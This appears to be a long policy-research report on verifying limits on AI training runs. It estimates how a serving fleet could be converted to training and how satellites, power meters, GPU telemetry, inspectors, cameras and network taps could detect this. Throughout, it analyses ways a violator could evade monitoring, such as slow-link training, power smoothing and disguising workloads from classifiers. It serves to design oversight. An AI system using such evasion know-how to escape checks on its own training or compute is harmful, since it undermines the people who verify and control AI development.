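The calculation favors the violator by assuming that nothing breaks and that communication never interrupts computation. It also assumes compression, without which the estimated slowdown rises to between 1,500-fold and 8,000-fold. Lucid Computing estimates that eightfold compression and an unusually narrow model would together reduce the slowdown to about 140-fold, and that it could fall to 25-fold if the operator could choose which racks sit behind which router. The slowdown would also shrink in proportion if the cap were raised, and it would be smaller for a model only twice the size of current ones. Lucid Computing published these figures before anyone had tried to defeat the design.

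| Training run and limit | Estimated slowdown | Length of a 90-day run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-sized model, 125 KB/s per pod | About 100× | 25 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| 60-trillion-parameter model, 125 MB/s per rack, random routing | At least 350× | 86 years | Lucid Computing |
| Same, with better compression and a narrow model | About 140× | 35 years | Lucid Computing |
| Same as the 350× case, but operator assigns racks to routers | As low as 25× | 6 years | Lucid Computing |
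| Infrequent synchronization, 10,000 groups | 6× | 18 months | Epoch AI |
| Infrequent synchronization, 8 groups | 1.5× | 4.5 months | Epoch AI |

The last two rows include only the extra computation, on the assumption that the network causes no delay. They apply to models that fit in one group of chips, so they don't contradict the rows above them.

### Convert or train in place?

If the slowdown is anywhere near 350-fold, a 90-day run would take about 86 years. No government would wait that long, so a violator would have to convert the fleet, and conversion is the greater concern. If the slowdown is only threefold, which is between Epoch AI's two figures, the same run would take 270 days. A violator might well accept that delay to avoid having technicians move cables in front of a camera.

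The comparison also depends on the conversion time. If a run takes T days on a proper training network, conversion takes C days, and the slow links make the run s times as long, training in place finishes first when

s × T < C + T, or s < 1 + C/T.

For a 90-day run, the conversion times estimated in earlier sections give these break-even points:

| Starting condition | Conversion time | Training in place is faster if the slowdown is below |
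|---|---|---|
| Training network intact | 1–3 days | 1.01–1.03× |
| Network limited, equipment on site | 1–8 days | 1.01–1.09× |
| No training network, parts in stock | 10 days to 7 weeks | 1.1–1.5× |
| No training network, parts on order | 3–13 months | 2–5.4× |
| Chips locked into small sets, replacements on order | 5–13 months | 2.7–5.4× |

An operator that can restore its network within days will therefore finish sooner by converting, unless the slow links barely delay training. An operator that would have to wait a year for parts could accept a fivefold slowdown. Measures that make conversion harder push a violator toward training on the fleet as it is, so they achieve little unless the remaining links are slow enough to prevent that.

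A violator has to weigh speed against the risk of discovery. In the threefold case, training in place leaves the run exposed for 180 days longer. If monitors have a 1 percent chance each day of recognizing a training run, they have an 84 percent chance of catching it during those extra days, and converting is safer unless the conversion is more likely to be noticed than that. If the daily chance is 0.1 percent, the chance over the extra days is only about 16 percent, and even a modest risk of discovery during the conversion would favor training in place. Cameras meant to detect only rewiring may therefore lead a violator to train without rewiring rather than prevent the run.

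Training in place could also disrupt the service less. Douillard and colleagues tested a day-night pattern in which a training run gains groups of chips when they are idle and gives them back later. For a 2-billion-parameter model, using four times as many groups for half the computation cut training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for ordinary training. An operator could add idle serving racks to a run at night in the same way, and users would have little reason to notice.

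A violator with a large fleet can also offset the slowdown by using more chips. At a threefold slowdown, about 49,000 accelerators could in principle finish in the same 90 days as 16,384 on a proper network, although more groups would waste more computation. Extra chips don't help much against a 350-fold slowdown. For a very large reference run, Lucid Computing calculates that even 10,000 racks, or 720,000 GPUs, would need about four years.

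### Reinforcement learning

All of these estimates concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts at tasks. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took about 70, 85 and over 90 percent of the time. In the paper's own tests, generation took 49 percent, or 58 percent when the model reasoned at length.

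The same software that serves users generates the attempts. Gholipour and colleagues point out some differences from serving. For instance, an update may have to wait for the slowest attempt, and the training program needs the probability of each token as well as the text. Neither difference would be obvious from measuring only how much data leaves a pod.

A pod that only generates attempts takes in new parameters and sends out text, but never has to send gradients. This defeats the one-way limiter described earlier, which would let data into a pod freely but allow very little out.

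The incoming parameters are also easy to compress. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of a model's parameters are unchanged after each step at the 16-bit precision used to generate text. Reinforcement learning usually changes a parameter too little to alter its rounded value. By sending only the values that differed, they reduced each update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes with no loss of accuracy. They calculate that the GPUs could then stay busy 90 percent of the time on a connection of about 0.2 Gb/s instead of 20 Gb/s. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, report a similar reduction of about 100-fold.

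A 0.2 Gb/s connection is within Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s but is 200 times Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s. At the tighter cap, the 140-megabyte update would take about 19 minutes to arrive. An update for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 18 hours if the same share of its parameters changed. The tighter cap would therefore still slow reinforcement learning on a large model.

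Someone also has to compute the updates, which requires ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that generating text used four times as much computing power as training in INTELLECT-2, a Prime Intellect run that used over 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. At that ratio, a fleet of 16,384 GPUs would need about 3,300 for the updates. Those GPUs would fill 26 pods, which would have to exchange gradients across the limits between pods. The operator could avoid this by computing the updates on a separate training cluster. An agreement that permitted small training clusters would therefore have to count the serving machines that generate text for them.

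The frequency of parameter updates might reveal such a run. A public service can use the same parameters for weeks, but Epoch AI notes that the generating machines in reinforcement learning are often only two to five steps behind the latest version. Limiting how often a pod may load new parameters would hinder reinforcement learning and barely affect serving. Scher and Thiergart's cap, which has an exception for loading once every 48 hours, would have roughly this effect if it were tight enough to keep updates from arriving at other times.

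Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that generating training data might one day cost more than the training itself, and that network limits would not slow data generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say research is still needed on whether reinforcement learning under such limits could make models significantly more capable.

### Models that fit in one pod

Network limits between pods don't affect a run that stays inside one pod, and a modern pod can do a lot of training. Lucid Computing assumes that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs sustains 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, the rack could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly 6 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used to train Llama 3.1 405B. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet, took about 6 × 10²² operations, which the same rack could do in two and a half days.

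A fleet of 228 racks could train 228 such models at once. This would let a company test many training ideas in parallel and save the best for a larger run later, though it would not produce one large model. The company could also fine-tune existing models or run reinforcement learning within each rack. Lucid Computing excludes all of this from its estimates and leaves it to a later stage of verification, in which inspectors would rerun samples of the work. Smaller pods would restrict such training further but would also serve the largest models less efficiently.

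## What satellites, thermal images and power meters show

Even a training run that needs no new cables draws power and gives off heat, and outsiders can observe some of both without the operator's consent. xAI's sites in and near Memphis are the best-documented example. Since 2025, campaigners, journalists and analysts have photographed them from aircraft, drones and satellites, and have more than once found equipment the company had not disclosed.

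### Counting turbines in Memphis

xAI brought gas turbines to its first Memphis site, Colossus, because the grid could not supply enough power. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, aerial photographs that the center obtained on April 9, 2025, showed 35 turbines. xAI had filed permit applications for 15, as Wilkins (2025), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Doing Something Horrid to Power His AI Data Center*, points out. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 of the 35 were running. On April 24 the center obtained thermal images in which more than 30 were hot (Gas Outlook puts the number at 33). Two flights about two weeks apart had established both how many machines xAI had installed and how many it was using.

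Observers did the same at the power plant that xAI built for its second site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* dates its thermal drone footage to late January 2026, and DroneXL (2026) reports that thermal images from that time show at least 15 turbines running. Almost two weeks earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency had clarified that such turbines need permits. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the count as of July, citing regulators' emails. Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) gives 69 for the same month, perhaps because it counts temporary turbines rather than unpermitted ones. Novaknown also reports that the news site Canary Media counted 720 Tesla battery containers at Colossus 2 in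 a satellite image from July 11. Neither Tesla nor xAI's parent company has confirmed that number.

These discoveries came late, even though xAI was publicizing the project. The photographs of the 35 turbines were taken more than eight months after Musk announced that training had begun. An observer can tell from the turbines how much power a site can use, but not what its chips do with it. The original Colossus apparently switched from training to serving when Anthropic took it over, and the switch needed no new building, chiller or turbine that a satellite could have photographed.

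### Estimating chips from fans

Epoch AI applies similar methods to data centers around the world. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find sites through news, permits and company statements, then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

Epoch AI's analysts use two kinds of satellite image. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, at 10 meters per pixel, and the images are free. They are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count cooling fans, the analysts buy commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, or order new ones. Each cooling fan at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is 5.5 meters across, which is about 18 pixels in a commercial image and half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. The analysts sometimes also use drone video and thermal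 images to find out whether a site is operating.

From the fans they work toward the number of chips:

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power of the computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment).

Epoch AI estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At sites where it had only a rougher value for comparison, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value. It expects an estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Errors may be larger at new sites, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same comparison data. It also once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized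 as unrealistic for a building that size.

Even the normal error is large compared with these training runs. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts and the overhead factor is 1.74, as for NVIDIA's GB200 racks, 100 megawatts of computing equipment corresponds to about 48,000 chips. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range from 34,000 to 67,000. An analyst could overlook a group as large as the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 3.1, or infer one that doesn't exist.

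Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Data centers under 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI's model can't estimate their capacity, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. The analysts also often can't tell which company uses a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

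The method is most useful against a violator that builds a separate training cluster on undeveloped land. Land clearing, steel frames and rows of chillers stay visible for months, and even the free images show land clearing. Images can also confirm that work has stopped, as they did when Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025.

### A new network in an old building

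A conversion inside an existing hall offers much less to photograph. Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) has the best published figures for how much power a training network adds. It describes a 150-megawatt data center with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. The three layers of switches in the training network use 11.1 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, or 8 to 9 percent of the site's power. In a comparable design with H100s, the network's share was 6 percent.

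Meta's figures agree with the earlier estimate of about 5.1 megawatts for a three-layer network joining 32,768 accelerators, at a site that would draw about 59 megawatts in all. The compact network of 384 switches would add 1.3 percent, and the version with one port per tray about half that. A satellite estimate with a typical error of up to 40 percent could not detect any of these changes. The utility's meter would record an extra 5 megawatts, but a serving fleet's demand varies by more than that between day and night. An operator short of power would also turn off some accelerators to free power for the switches, which would cancel the increase.

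New cooling equipment would stand out only if the operator built the three-layer network, the largest one, and had no spare cooling. Based on the Colossus 2 count described earlier, each chiller can cool about 1.7 megawatts of equipment. At that rate, the three-layer network would need three more chillers than the roughly 35 the site would already have. An analyst comparing two sharp images could find the new ones. The compact network would need less than half of one chiller's capacity, so the operator would probably add none.

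Deliveries and workers are visible for shorter periods. The parts for the largest network would fill roughly ten shipping containers, and a 12-meter container spans 40 pixels in a commercial image. But the containers would look like any other delivery, and a satellite would have to pass while they were in the yard. Two hundred installers might fill a parking lot that is usually half empty, but fifty people working in shifts, or a crew arriving by bus, would be much harder to notice. Sentinel-2 would pass two to four times during a conversion of 10 to 20 days, clouds would sometimes block its view, and its pixels are larger than a car. Someone would have to order sharper images, and probably wouldn't order them often enough unless they already suspected the site.

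Replacing the accelerators would cause the most truck traffic. If a truck carries ten racks, an operator needs 23 truckloads to bring in 228 new racks and another 23 to take the old ones away. But companies also replace their chips for legitimate reasons, so seeing the trucks would justify an inspection, but observers couldn't tell from them what the new racks were for.

### Why training makes a site's power swing

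Power use can reveal more than images because it rises and falls in a regular pattern during training but not during serving. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains the pattern. In each training step, all the GPUs first compute and then exchange data, and computing needs much more power. Tens of thousands of GPUs switch between the two at the same time, so their power swings add up. In a serving fleet, thousands of copies of the model start and finish their work at different times, so most of their fluctuations cancel.

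Published figures for the size of the swings vary. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by about 80 percent almost instantly when communication begins. If 50,000 GPUs drawing 700 watts each did this together, the site's demand would drop by 28 megawatts. Swings can be smaller in practice because well-written training software overlaps communication with computation. Ardestani and colleagues also found that different GPUs and racks peak milliseconds apart, which evens out the total slightly. Wilkins reports that Musk has mentioned fluctuations of 10 to 20 megawatts at the first Memphis site, which the utility then expected to draw 150 megawatts at full power.

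Grid operators treat this as a serious problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, warns that a large data center's demand may drop by 300 megawatts in moments and return just as quickly, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks*. In May 2026 NERC issued its most serious type of alert about large computing loads, citing events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of demand disappeared within seconds (Cuthrell, 2026). Those events are weaker evidence about training, because a serving site can also disconnect suddenly.

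*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that because a training job keeps its chips in lockstep, the sudden changes in power draw at the racks also appear at the substation and the grid connection. Chatterjee (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lists oscillations from data centers at 0.1 to 1 and 5 to 59 cycles per second. A grid operator could therefore record signs of a large training run without entering the site. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not produce similar patterns.

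A slower sign of conversion would show up even in hourly power readings. A serving fleet's power use rises and falls with its users' waking hours, while a long training run draws about the same average power day and night, so a conversion would flatten the daily curve. But a flat curve alone would prove little, because companies such as Alibaba already fill their idle hours with batch work.

### Smoothing for the grid's sake

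Operators have good reasons to remove the fast power swings, and doing so also removes the evidence. NVIDIA's GB200 has built-in controls that limit how quickly its power draw can change and keep it above a minimum. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that gives GPUs filler work when their power draw would otherwise dip. Oracle prefers this partly because, it says, the smoothing hardware in some NVIDIA racks wears out in one to two years.

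Meta also uses filler work. Its program can make each GB200 draw up to 800 watts and backs off when it would slow the real job. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the training pulses across a region's cluster and slowed training by less than 3 percent. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads the 80 percent drop over tens of seconds. Large batteries could also smooth the swings. Novaknown says the ones at Colossus 2 let the site buy electricity when demand is low and leave the grid for up to four hours when the utility asks. Tesla and xAI's parent company have not published the system's specifications, so it is unclear whether the batteries also absorb the swings from training.

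A steady power reading is therefore poor evidence that a site is only serving users. Grid rules may soon require data centers to smooth their load, which would give an operator a legitimate reason to do so before a violation. E&E News quotes an engineer who expects NERC's work to lead to mandatory requirements for data centers. Power from on-site turbines may also never pass through the utility's meter.

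A verifier could partly solve this by placing its own meter between the batteries and the racks, where the load is still uneven. That would not help against filler work, which makes the GPUs themselves draw a steady load. An agreement might have to require operators to declare such programs, or to switch them off for short tests if the grid can tolerate it.

### Finding the rhythm at the site's meter

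*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how well a single power meter could detect a training run in a data center that was supposed to be serving. The main difficulty is that the power rhythm of training drifts, since hot chips or congested links can slow every step. The paper's program cuts the power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power in each piece fluctuates at each frequency. It then looks for a strong fluctuation whose frequency changes only slowly from one piece to the next. Training produces this pattern, but serving usually does not because its power fluctuates irregularly.

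When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the program recognized at least 96 percent of them from five minutes of data. Its false-alarm rate was 1 percent, so a verifier who judged every five-minute period separately would get about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's periods reduced the rate to about 0.1 percent per day.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the program found only about a third of the runs. Ordinary monitoring equipment is often too slow. For example, the sensors in Meta's racks average over one second, and Meta's system logs a reading only every few seconds. A verifier would need to install a faster meter, but such meters are common.

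Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding a training run, most of which barely affected detection. The most successful one hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but a day of observation still exposed at least 87 percent of the runs. With this method, a small test model needed about 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality.

All the power data in these tests was simulated. The training simulation used the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which takes its parameters from published measurements and in which computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each step. Kimpson and colleagues devised the serving simulation themselves and have not compared it with a real fleet. Regular batch inference could resemble training closely enough to set off the alarm. The program searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7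 cycles per second, but Llama's 6.2-second steps would repeat only 0.16 times a second. The program can search for slower rhythms if it uses longer pieces of data.

A site meter is least suited to detecting the slow-link training described in the previous section. If 128 pods train separately and exchange data only occasionally, their steps fall out of sync. Their combined power swings are then only about 11 times those of one pod (the square root of 128), rather than 128 times. Kimpson and colleagues tested only synchronized training, so nobody has shown that the method would find such a run.

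Adding up a site's total energy use is even less informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on A100 GPUs in which the energy needed for one operation varied widely. In the worst case, an energy reading could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. When the operator gave much more information and worked under tighter restrictions, the amount that could be hidden fell to about 6 percent.

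### Measuring individual chips

Closer measurements have given better results. Every recent NVIDIA data-center GPU reports its own power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these quantities once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. They then spent five rounds designing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises, which it had not seen before. The operator's software could also falsify the readings unless special hardware protected them.

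In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They also tested four disguises, each time with a classifier trained on only the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a further test raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would add weeks or months to a long run.

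*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe differently. The verifier first records the work that the operator has declared and later treats anything that looks different as suspicious, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. In one day of recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. The weak point is the first recording, because if training contaminates it, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of the failure.

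Both probe studies used a single GPU. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and at that rate probes on 16,384 GPUs would produce about 1,860 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips changed their behavior together, as they would in a large run. It could also fit probes to only a random sample of chips, since a run that uses most of the fleet would be hard to keep off every sampled chip. Either way, someone has to enter the building to install the probes, and the operator must not be able to tamper with them.

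### Signs of each kind of conversion

Outside observation is much more useful for some kinds of conversion than for others. The table applies to a verifier that can buy sharp images whenever it wants and has a fast meter on the site's power supply.

| What the operator does | What images could show | What the site's meter could show |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only software | Nothing | A training rhythm once the run starts |
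| Removes a bandwidth limit or replugs cables | Nothing | The same, perhaps after a small rise as switches come on |
| Rewires the network at patch panels or with optical switches | Nothing, or a few more cars | A training rhythm once the run starts |
| Installs a new training network | Some deliveries, more cars and possibly a few chillers | A rise of 1 to 9 percent, then a training rhythm |
| Replaces the accelerators | Dozens of truckloads | A dip while racks are out, then a training rhythm |
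| Trains over the existing slow links | Nothing | A weak rhythm, or none |
| Builds a separate cluster | Construction and cooling equipment, often months in advance | Nothing, because the new site has no such meter |

Smoothing could remove the rhythm from any of these rows. If the operator doesn't use it, meter readings don't reveal most of the conversion but could reveal the training run within a day. Other governments would then have almost all of a 90-day run in which to respond, even if the conversion took only a day. Satellite images give the earliest warning of a separate cluster and require no cooperation from the operator. Metering does require it, unless the grid operator shares its own fast measurements and the site generates no power.

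## What inspectors, cameras and network monitors would see

Most ways of converting a serving fleet change nothing that a satellite could photograph, so a verifier needs people or equipment inside the building to detect the preparations. No AI agreement allows such access yet, but several groups have proposed what inspectors should check, and their proposals fit together fairly well. The example here is a declared serving site with 228 racks of 72 accelerators, about as many accelerators as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

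### Inspecting a declared site

Inspectors need a list to compare with what they find in the building. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries report where their AI chips are and keep a registry of owners and locations, and that inspectors check the registry by looking for a random sample of the chips. For a serving site, the list should also cover the network, including spare switches and the position of every cable.

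The first inspection takes the most work. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to open the machines at least once and look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Scher and Thiergart say that a hidden wireless link of about 500 megabits per second, similar to a 5G phone's, could be enough to bring a pod into a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

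After that, inspectors would return less often. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect visits when the operator wants to repair or change equipment, when the verifier asks for a "challenge inspection" of a particular site, and at random times. A random visit could reveal a limiter in the wrong position, reconnected cables or new switches, but only if the change is still in place when the inspectors arrive. One person can reset 128 physical switches in about two hours, and twenty technicians can unplug 4,104 cables in half a day. An operator with a day's notice could undo either change and resume training after the inspectors left.

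A seal is a tag or cover that nobody can open and close again without leaving a visible trace. Harack and colleagues mention identifying chips with adhesive mixed with glitter, which forms a random pattern that an inspector can photograph and compare later. The same material could seal an unused port, a server tray or the door of a patch panel. Most seals reveal nothing about the operator's work, so operators have little reason to refuse them.

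Cameras record changes as they happen. Harack and colleagues propose adding infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, so that anyone tampering with the equipment would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. For instance, an accelerometer could detect a tray sliding out of its rack even if a technician's back blocked the camera.

Monitoring entrances is most useful when the operator still needs to bring in equipment. Arms-control inspectors have long used "portal monitoring", which means checking what passes through a site's few doors. A guard with a list of the declared inventory could stop ten containers of network parts or 228 replacement racks. This check would miss parts brought in before the agreement, though the first inspection might find them.

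Staff may know about a violation before any equipment moves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programs and interviews among six layers of verification, and consider them closer to ready than any new device. How well these methods work depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. If each participant had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent for the 200 people who install a new network, 18 percent for the twenty who replug cables, and 4 percent for the four who rewire a ring at patch panels. Harack and colleagues warn that a government could employ only trusted people or keep witnesses away from interviewers, so the true chances may be lower.

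| Measure | Steps it could reveal | Steps it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Stockpiled switches, extra racks, missing limiters | A change of software |
| Random visits | Reconnected cables, new trays of fiber, limiters in the wrong position | Anything the operator reverses before the visit |
| Cameras | Crews at racks and patch panels, limiters being switched | Software changes and redirected light in optical switches |
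| Seals | Opened trays, ports and panels, even if someone closed them again | Work on parts without seals |
| Monitored entrances | Deliveries of network parts or accelerators, unusually large crews | Parts already inside |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans, software preparation, secret purchases | Work by a small, loyal team |

### The chance of a visit

Suppose visits average one every 30 days and are equally likely on any day, however recent the last one was. The chance of at least one visit in *t* days is then

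1 − e^(−t/30).

If inspections come at random times, on average once every 30 days, the chance of at least one during a one-day conversion is 3 percent. For a 19-day conversion, the time NVIDIA gave for Colossus, it is 47 percent. If a 90-day training run follows those 19 days and inspectors can recognize the change at any point in either period, the chance rises to 97 percent.

These figures apply if every visit exposes the change. If a visit exposes it with probability *d*, the exponent becomes −dt/30. The last row of the table adds cameras with a 90 percent chance of catching the conversion while it happens.

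| | 1-day conversion | 19-day conversion | 19-day conversion and 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every visit exposes the change | 3% | 47% | 97% |
| Half of visits do | 2% | 27% | 84% |
| One visit in five does | 0.7% | 12% | 52% |
| Every visit does, and cameras catch 90% of conversions | 90% | 95% | 99.7% |

Cameras matter most for the fast conversions, because random visits would have to average three a day to give a 95 percent chance of interrupting a one-day job, which would practically require inspectors to live at the site. For a 19-day conversion, an average of one visit every six days would give the same chance. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips at first, with fewer inspections envisaged once secure monitoring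 hardware exists.

The rows for imperfect inspectors are also calculated as if each visit had an independent chance of detecting a conversion. That is reasonable if inspectors miss things because they happen to look at the wrong rack. But if they miss a conversion because it consists only of new software, repeat visits won't help. Similarly, cameras pointed at the network would keep missing changes made with optical switches, because nobody has to move a cable.

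Camera footage also reveals a conversion only once a person or program reviews it. If inspectors collect the recordings once a month, they could learn of a one-day conversion four weeks after it happened. Live transmission avoids this delay, but cameras and their connections fail, and an operator could carry out the conversion during a real or staged failure. An agreement would therefore need cameras with overlapping views and a rule that inspectors may visit immediately if any view is lost.

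### Checking a sample of racks

Inspectors don't have to examine every rack to find a large violation. If the operator has altered a fraction *p* of the racks, the chance that *n* randomly chosen racks include at least one altered rack is about

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 10 percent of racks are altered, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with 29 random checks. In a hall of 228 racks the chance is slightly higher, about 96 percent, because they never check the same rack twice. If they recognize an altered rack only half the time, they need about 59 checks for a 95 percent chance.

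Ten percent of the 228 racks is 23. If connected by a good network, 23 racks could do all the computation used to train Llama 3.1 in about 66 days, at the speed Lucid Computing assumes for a rack of GB200 GPUs. Inspectors would have to check many more racks to detect a smaller number of altered ones. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of two altered racks, they would have to check 177 of the 228. But two racks could not train a very large model in a reasonable time, so a verifier concerned with large runs can accept the risk of missing them.

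If two inspectors need an hour to compare one rack's cables, seals and serial numbers with the list, four pairs could check 29 racks in a working day and all 228 in a little over a week. Opening every tray to look for network adapters would take about nine hours per rack, at half an hour per tray. Inspectors could instead open one randomly chosen tray in each sampled rack, which works if the operator has altered the whole rack.

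The inspectors have to choose the racks after they arrive, and nobody should touch the other racks until the inspection is over. Otherwise the operator could restore the chosen racks before the inspectors check them.

If the world had ten million accelerators in sites of this size, there would be about 610 sites, and visiting each one monthly would take roughly 270 full-time inspectors, not counting travel. This assumes that eight people spend one day at each site per visit, which adds up to about 58,500 working days a year. Stationing ten inspectors at every site would take 6,100 people. Harack and colleagues likewise judge that occasional sampling is feasible but frequent inspection of every chip is not.

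### Repairs that resemble violations

Technicians routinely open trays and replace cables. Meta's Llama cluster, about as large as the example site, had almost eight unexpected interruptions a day. Suppose the serving site needs four tray repairs a day. Each would break a seal and appear on camera, so the verifier would have about 120 events a month to explain at this site alone. If inspectors found 5 percent of them suspicious, they would have six false alarms a month.

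Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector oversee repairs inside a sealed pod, and call for more research on how much this would slow the operator down. The operator could limit the delay by switching off faulty trays, running the service on spare capacity, and doing a week's repairs together while an inspector is present. A service that has to restore every rack immediately would need an inspector on call day and night.

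A verifier can distinguish a conversion from maintenance partly by its size. Twenty technicians refitting network adapters would open about 960 trays a day, compared with the usual four. The verifier could set an alarm at, say, twenty trays in a day and check isolated repairs at the next visit. A coolant leak or a defective batch of parts could also trigger the alarm by affecting dozens of trays at once, but it would leave broken parts that an inspector could examine.

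A violator could avoid triggering that alarm by working slowly. If it altered four extra trays a day, disguised as repairs, it would need almost three years to convert the whole site and three and a half months to convert 23 racks. Random checks during that time would probably find some of the altered racks. The violator would be less likely to be caught if it altered only a few racks, but that would limit what it could train.

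Limiters with a physical switch also create false alarms, because pods sometimes need the fast setting to load a model. If each of 128 pods opened its switch once every 48 hours for this purpose, cameras would record 64 permitted openings a day. If each opening lasted five minutes, an average of 0.2 switches would be open at any moment, whereas a large training run needs most of them open together. An alarm could therefore be set to ignore one open switch but go off at ten.

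### Recording network traffic

A conversion that needs only new software still changes the network traffic, and a tap can record that change. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, updated April 2026) discusses three places for taps: the fibers between the site and the outside world, the links to storage, and the links of the training network.

On an optical link, the simplest tap is a splitter that diverts 5 or 10 percent of the light to a recorder. The recorder timestamps the data and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data does. The verifier receives the hashes and timestamps, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility. Software there checks whether the data belong to the work the operator declared, for instance by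 running the declared model on the same prompts, and gives the verifier only the result.

Taps on the external links are very cheap because serving sends little data out of the building. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs generating 385,000 tokens a second, each with about 250 bytes of formatting, send 0.77 gigabits per second. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even with 100 times that traffic, the tap equipment would cost $885,000, about 0.01 percent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus.

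Taps on internal links would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the site's cost, depending on which links they cover and whether the operator has to replace transceivers. Cankaya prices a unit of 256 GPUs at $12 million, so a site with 64 units would cost about $768 million. External taps for that site would cost less than $77,000, and internal taps $1.5 million to $11.5 million. For taps on storage links, Cankaya estimates 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the site's cost in the main text, but a worked example in the appendix comes to 0.6 to 0.75 percent even without new transceivers.

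The training network would carry far too much data to record in full. Cankaya's design puts a splitter on every link between units and uses an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Since training repeats the same exchanges for weeks, a small sample is enough. If gradients cross the links a tenth of the time, 29 random samples have a 95 percent chance of catching some, which takes about half a minute at one sample per second. Matching the captured data to declared work would take much longer, so the speed of that analysis would determine how soon a verifier learned of the violation.

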